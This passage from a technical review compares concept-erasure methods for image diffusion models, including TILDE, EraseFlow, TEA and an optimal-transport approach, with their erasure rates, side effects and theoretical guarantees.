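| Concept Ablation | 61% | 91% | 97% | 59% | 86% | 72% | 152 |
| UCE | 62% | 87% | 92% | 57% | 29% | 93% | 138 |
| DUO | 91% | 76% | 97% | 46% | 56% | 49% | 358 |
| ESD-u | 74% | 58% | 97% | 36% | 55% | 81% | 254 |
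| EraseFlow | 82% | 53% | 99% | 16% | 86% | 52% | 400 |

Of the six methods in the table, TILDE erased the most, or tied for the most, in all three categories. MACE, which is not in the table, removed the erased style from every picture, but its accuracy on related styles fell to 3%. TILDE needed no surrogate or retain set, and its accuracy on general prompts stayed between 84% and 87%, compared with 89% for the original model. But for characters and styles, it led Concept Ablation, which does name a surrogate, by only a few points. Concept Ablation erased Brad Pitt about as well as TILDE did (99% against 98%) and kept 70% accuracy on related people, compared with 55% for TILDE. For objects, TILDE erased much more than Concept Ablation and UCE but also damaged neighbouring concepts more, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better at the same level of erasure.

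An explicit preserve step still helps. Adding prompts about related characters to the training raised accuracy on concepts close to Pikachu from 76% to 84% without weakening the erasure.

The FADE scores, which compare each edited model with a retrained one, cover only three styles. TILDE has the lowest score, but UCE is close behind even though it left most styles in place. Both scores are far from the 1.9 that Cho and colleagues measured between two retrained models, although the set-ups may differ. So either the reweighted distribution is a poor match for retraining, or training doesn't bring the model close to that distribution.

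George and colleagues say TILDE preserves diversity, but they don't measure diversity separately. Their FID compares pictures for kept prompts with the original model's, so it would reflect some loss of variety. TILDE scored 9.6, worse than Concept Ablation (7.3) and EraseDiff (6.8). The strongest evidence is the Pikachu experiment, in which accuracy on general prompts collapsed when they kept the same energy but trained the model only to maximise a reward. This shows the value of limiting the change to the model, but not that prompts for Pikachu now produce varied pictures.

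CLIP scores on the erased prompts hint at what the replacements are like. For Pikachu, TILDE scored 29.9, close to DUO's 30.9. For bananas, it scored only 22.6, compared with 29.4 for DUO, which removed bananas from all its pictures. For dogs, it scored 21.8, about the same as Scissorhands, which had badly damaged its model. These low scores could mean that the rest of the scene disappeared along with the object, as might happen when harmless pictures are rare. They could also come from TILDE's training, which makes the model's pictures look less like "banana" to the same CLIP network and so lowers the score of any prompt containing that word. Scoring only the rest of the scene could settle the question.

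### EraseFlow: whole sequences with a surrogate

EraseFlow also uses a GFlowNet but keeps a named surrogate. Kusumba and colleagues use "fully dressed" for nudity, "art" for a painter's style, and "white horse" for the wings of a Pegasus. For each update, the model generates a complete denoising sequence from the surrogate prompt. Training then evaluates that sequence as if the prompt had been the erased concept, and reduces

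$$\Bigl(\log Z + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_{\theta'}(z_{t-1} \mid z_t, c_e) - \log b - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log q(z_t \mid z_{t-1})\Bigr)^2.$$

Here $q$ is the fixed process that adds noise, $b$ is a constant reward given to every sequence from the surrogate, and $Z$ is a number that the model learns. Because the reward is constant, the developer needs no detector.

Kusumba and colleagues prove that if this loss reaches zero, the edited model's distribution for the erased concept equals the original model's distribution for the surrogate. Concept Ablation has the same target, so the surrogate determines the output in both methods. The proof assumes that the original model satisfies the same condition for the surrogate prompt. For an accurate diffusion model, the difference between the two sums is the log-probability of the finished picture, apart from a term for the starting noise. The condition can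 therefore hold only if all the surrogate's pictures are about equally likely.

Training doesn't seem to get close to the solution in the proof. The loss depends only on the difference between $\log Z$ and $\log b$, so a fully trained $Z$ could cancel out any choice of $b$. But in tests, erasure was poor when $\log b$ was 1 or less and best when it was between 2 and 3. The method makes only 20 updates, which takes about three minutes.

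Naming a surrogate is useful when the erased concept is a detail. Kusumba and colleagues removed the Nike logo from shoes, the Coca-Cola logo from bottles and the wings from a Pegasus. They scored each picture on whether the detail was gone and whether the rest of the prompt was still depicted. ESD removed the details more often, scoring 94 for removal to EraseFlow's 82. EraseFlow led 76 to 59 on the total score, which also counts what should remain. Replacing "Pegasus" with "white horse" specifies what the model should keep, which ESD's formula doesn't do.

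An attack that searches for prompts to bring nudity back succeeded 34% of the time against EraseFlow, compared with 79% against ESD and 17% against AdvUnlearn, which took a full day to train.

The two GFlowNet papers report conflicting results on side effects. Kusumba and colleagues report a slightly better FID than the original model's on everyday captions (17.9 against 18.9). In George and colleagues' tests, erasing characters with EraseFlow left only 16% accuracy on related characters and 57% on general prompts. Part of the gap arises because the captions rarely test neighbouring concepts. The settings may explain more of it, since Kusumba and colleagues tuned the training schedule separately for nudity, styles and details, and never tested it on characters.

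### TEA: safe prompts as a boundary

TEA trains only the text encoder, so that its classifier mistakes the token vectors of unwanted prompts for those of safe ones. A second loss term keeps the safe prompts' vectors close to their original values. *TEA* supports this with a bound on the chance that the concept appears:

$$\Pr(\text{concept} \mid \text{unwanted prompts}) \le \Pr(\text{concept} \mid \text{safe prompts}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d,$$

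where $d$ measures how well the best classifier can still separate the two groups of vectors. If no classifier can separate them, the unwanted prompts are as safe as the safe ones. Like the theorem behind Selective Amnesia, the bound covers only whether the concept appears.

Ideally, the two groups of vectors have identical distributions. The safe prompts then act together as a surrogate, though no unwanted prompt has its own replacement. The training data pair "topless woman in garden" with prompts such as "woman in floral summer dress in garden", but the loss doesn't use the pairing, so the encoder could in principle give the garden prompt the vectors of a safe prompt about a beach and still satisfy the classifier. The garden probably stays in the image because training starts from the original encoder and stops after about five seconds, before the vectors have moved far.

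The wording of the safe prompts matters a little. Across three sets of adversarial prompts, the average success rate was 2.5% when the safe prompts only deleted the unwanted word and 1.1% when they substituted clothing.

Tests with celebrities suggest that the resulting pictures are usable. After TEA erased up to ten people from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a detector recognised them in fewer than 1% of pictures but still found a face in at least 96.8%. ESD left out the face in 26% to 34% of pictures. When TEA erased ten people, recognition of 100 other celebrities fell from 89.8% to 82.6%, so the encoder had also moved some of its vectors for people the developer wanted to keep.

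### Unbalanced optimal transport

Optimal transport turns one distribution into another in the way that minimizes a total penalty. The unbalanced version allows the result to differ from the second distribution, but adds a penalty for any mismatch. Choi and colleagues set a high penalty on pictures of the erased concept, so that drawing them would add more to the total than the mismatch from leaving them out.

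They define the concept by its position in the feature space of a recognition network. For the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10, they average the features of 512 example pictures to find the concept's centre. Let $d(x')$ be the distance of an edited picture $x'$ from that centre, and $x$ the picture that the original model draws from the same noise. The cost is

$$\mathrm{cost}(x, x') = \begin{cases} \lambda\,\bigl(m - d(x')\bigr) & \text{if } d(x') < m, \\ \kappa\,\|x - x'\|_2^2 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

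Inside the margin $m$, the loss pushes the image away from the concept, and outside it, the loss keeps the image close to the original, pixel by pixel. Together with the penalty on unrealistic images, this favours a replacement with the same layout and colours as the original. The published examples of erased ships mostly look like this.

The margin partly takes the place of the surrogate used in other methods, because it determines how far a picture has to move. In a test on ships, a margin of 0.34 worked best. At 0.30 or less, traces of ships remained, and at 0.40 or more, the edit damaged neighbouring classes.

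Choi and colleagues erased three CIFAR-10 classes, one at a time, from a one-step generator that takes no prompt. On average, the erased class appeared 86% less often, and FID on the remaining classes was 7.0, compared with 4.6 for the original model. Selective Amnesia reduced the erased class by 73%, with an FID of 51.6. But they had trained this baseline to replace the class with noise, and because the generator takes no prompt, the noise appeared among the images used to compute FID. Selective Amnesia's higher FID therefore reflects the noise itself as well as any damage to other classes. On a second generator, Choi and colleagues' method reduced the erased class by 92% but raised FID from 8.0 to 19.5.

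For larger pictures, they narrowed the range of replacements. When they erased goldfish from a generator trained on ImageNet, they restricted the training labels to goldfish and 36 other aquatic classes so that related animals would replace the goldfish. Goldfish became 85% less common, and FID on the other aquatic classes rose from 11.6 to 20.2. The developer no longer had to name one replacement but did have to choose the group it would come from.
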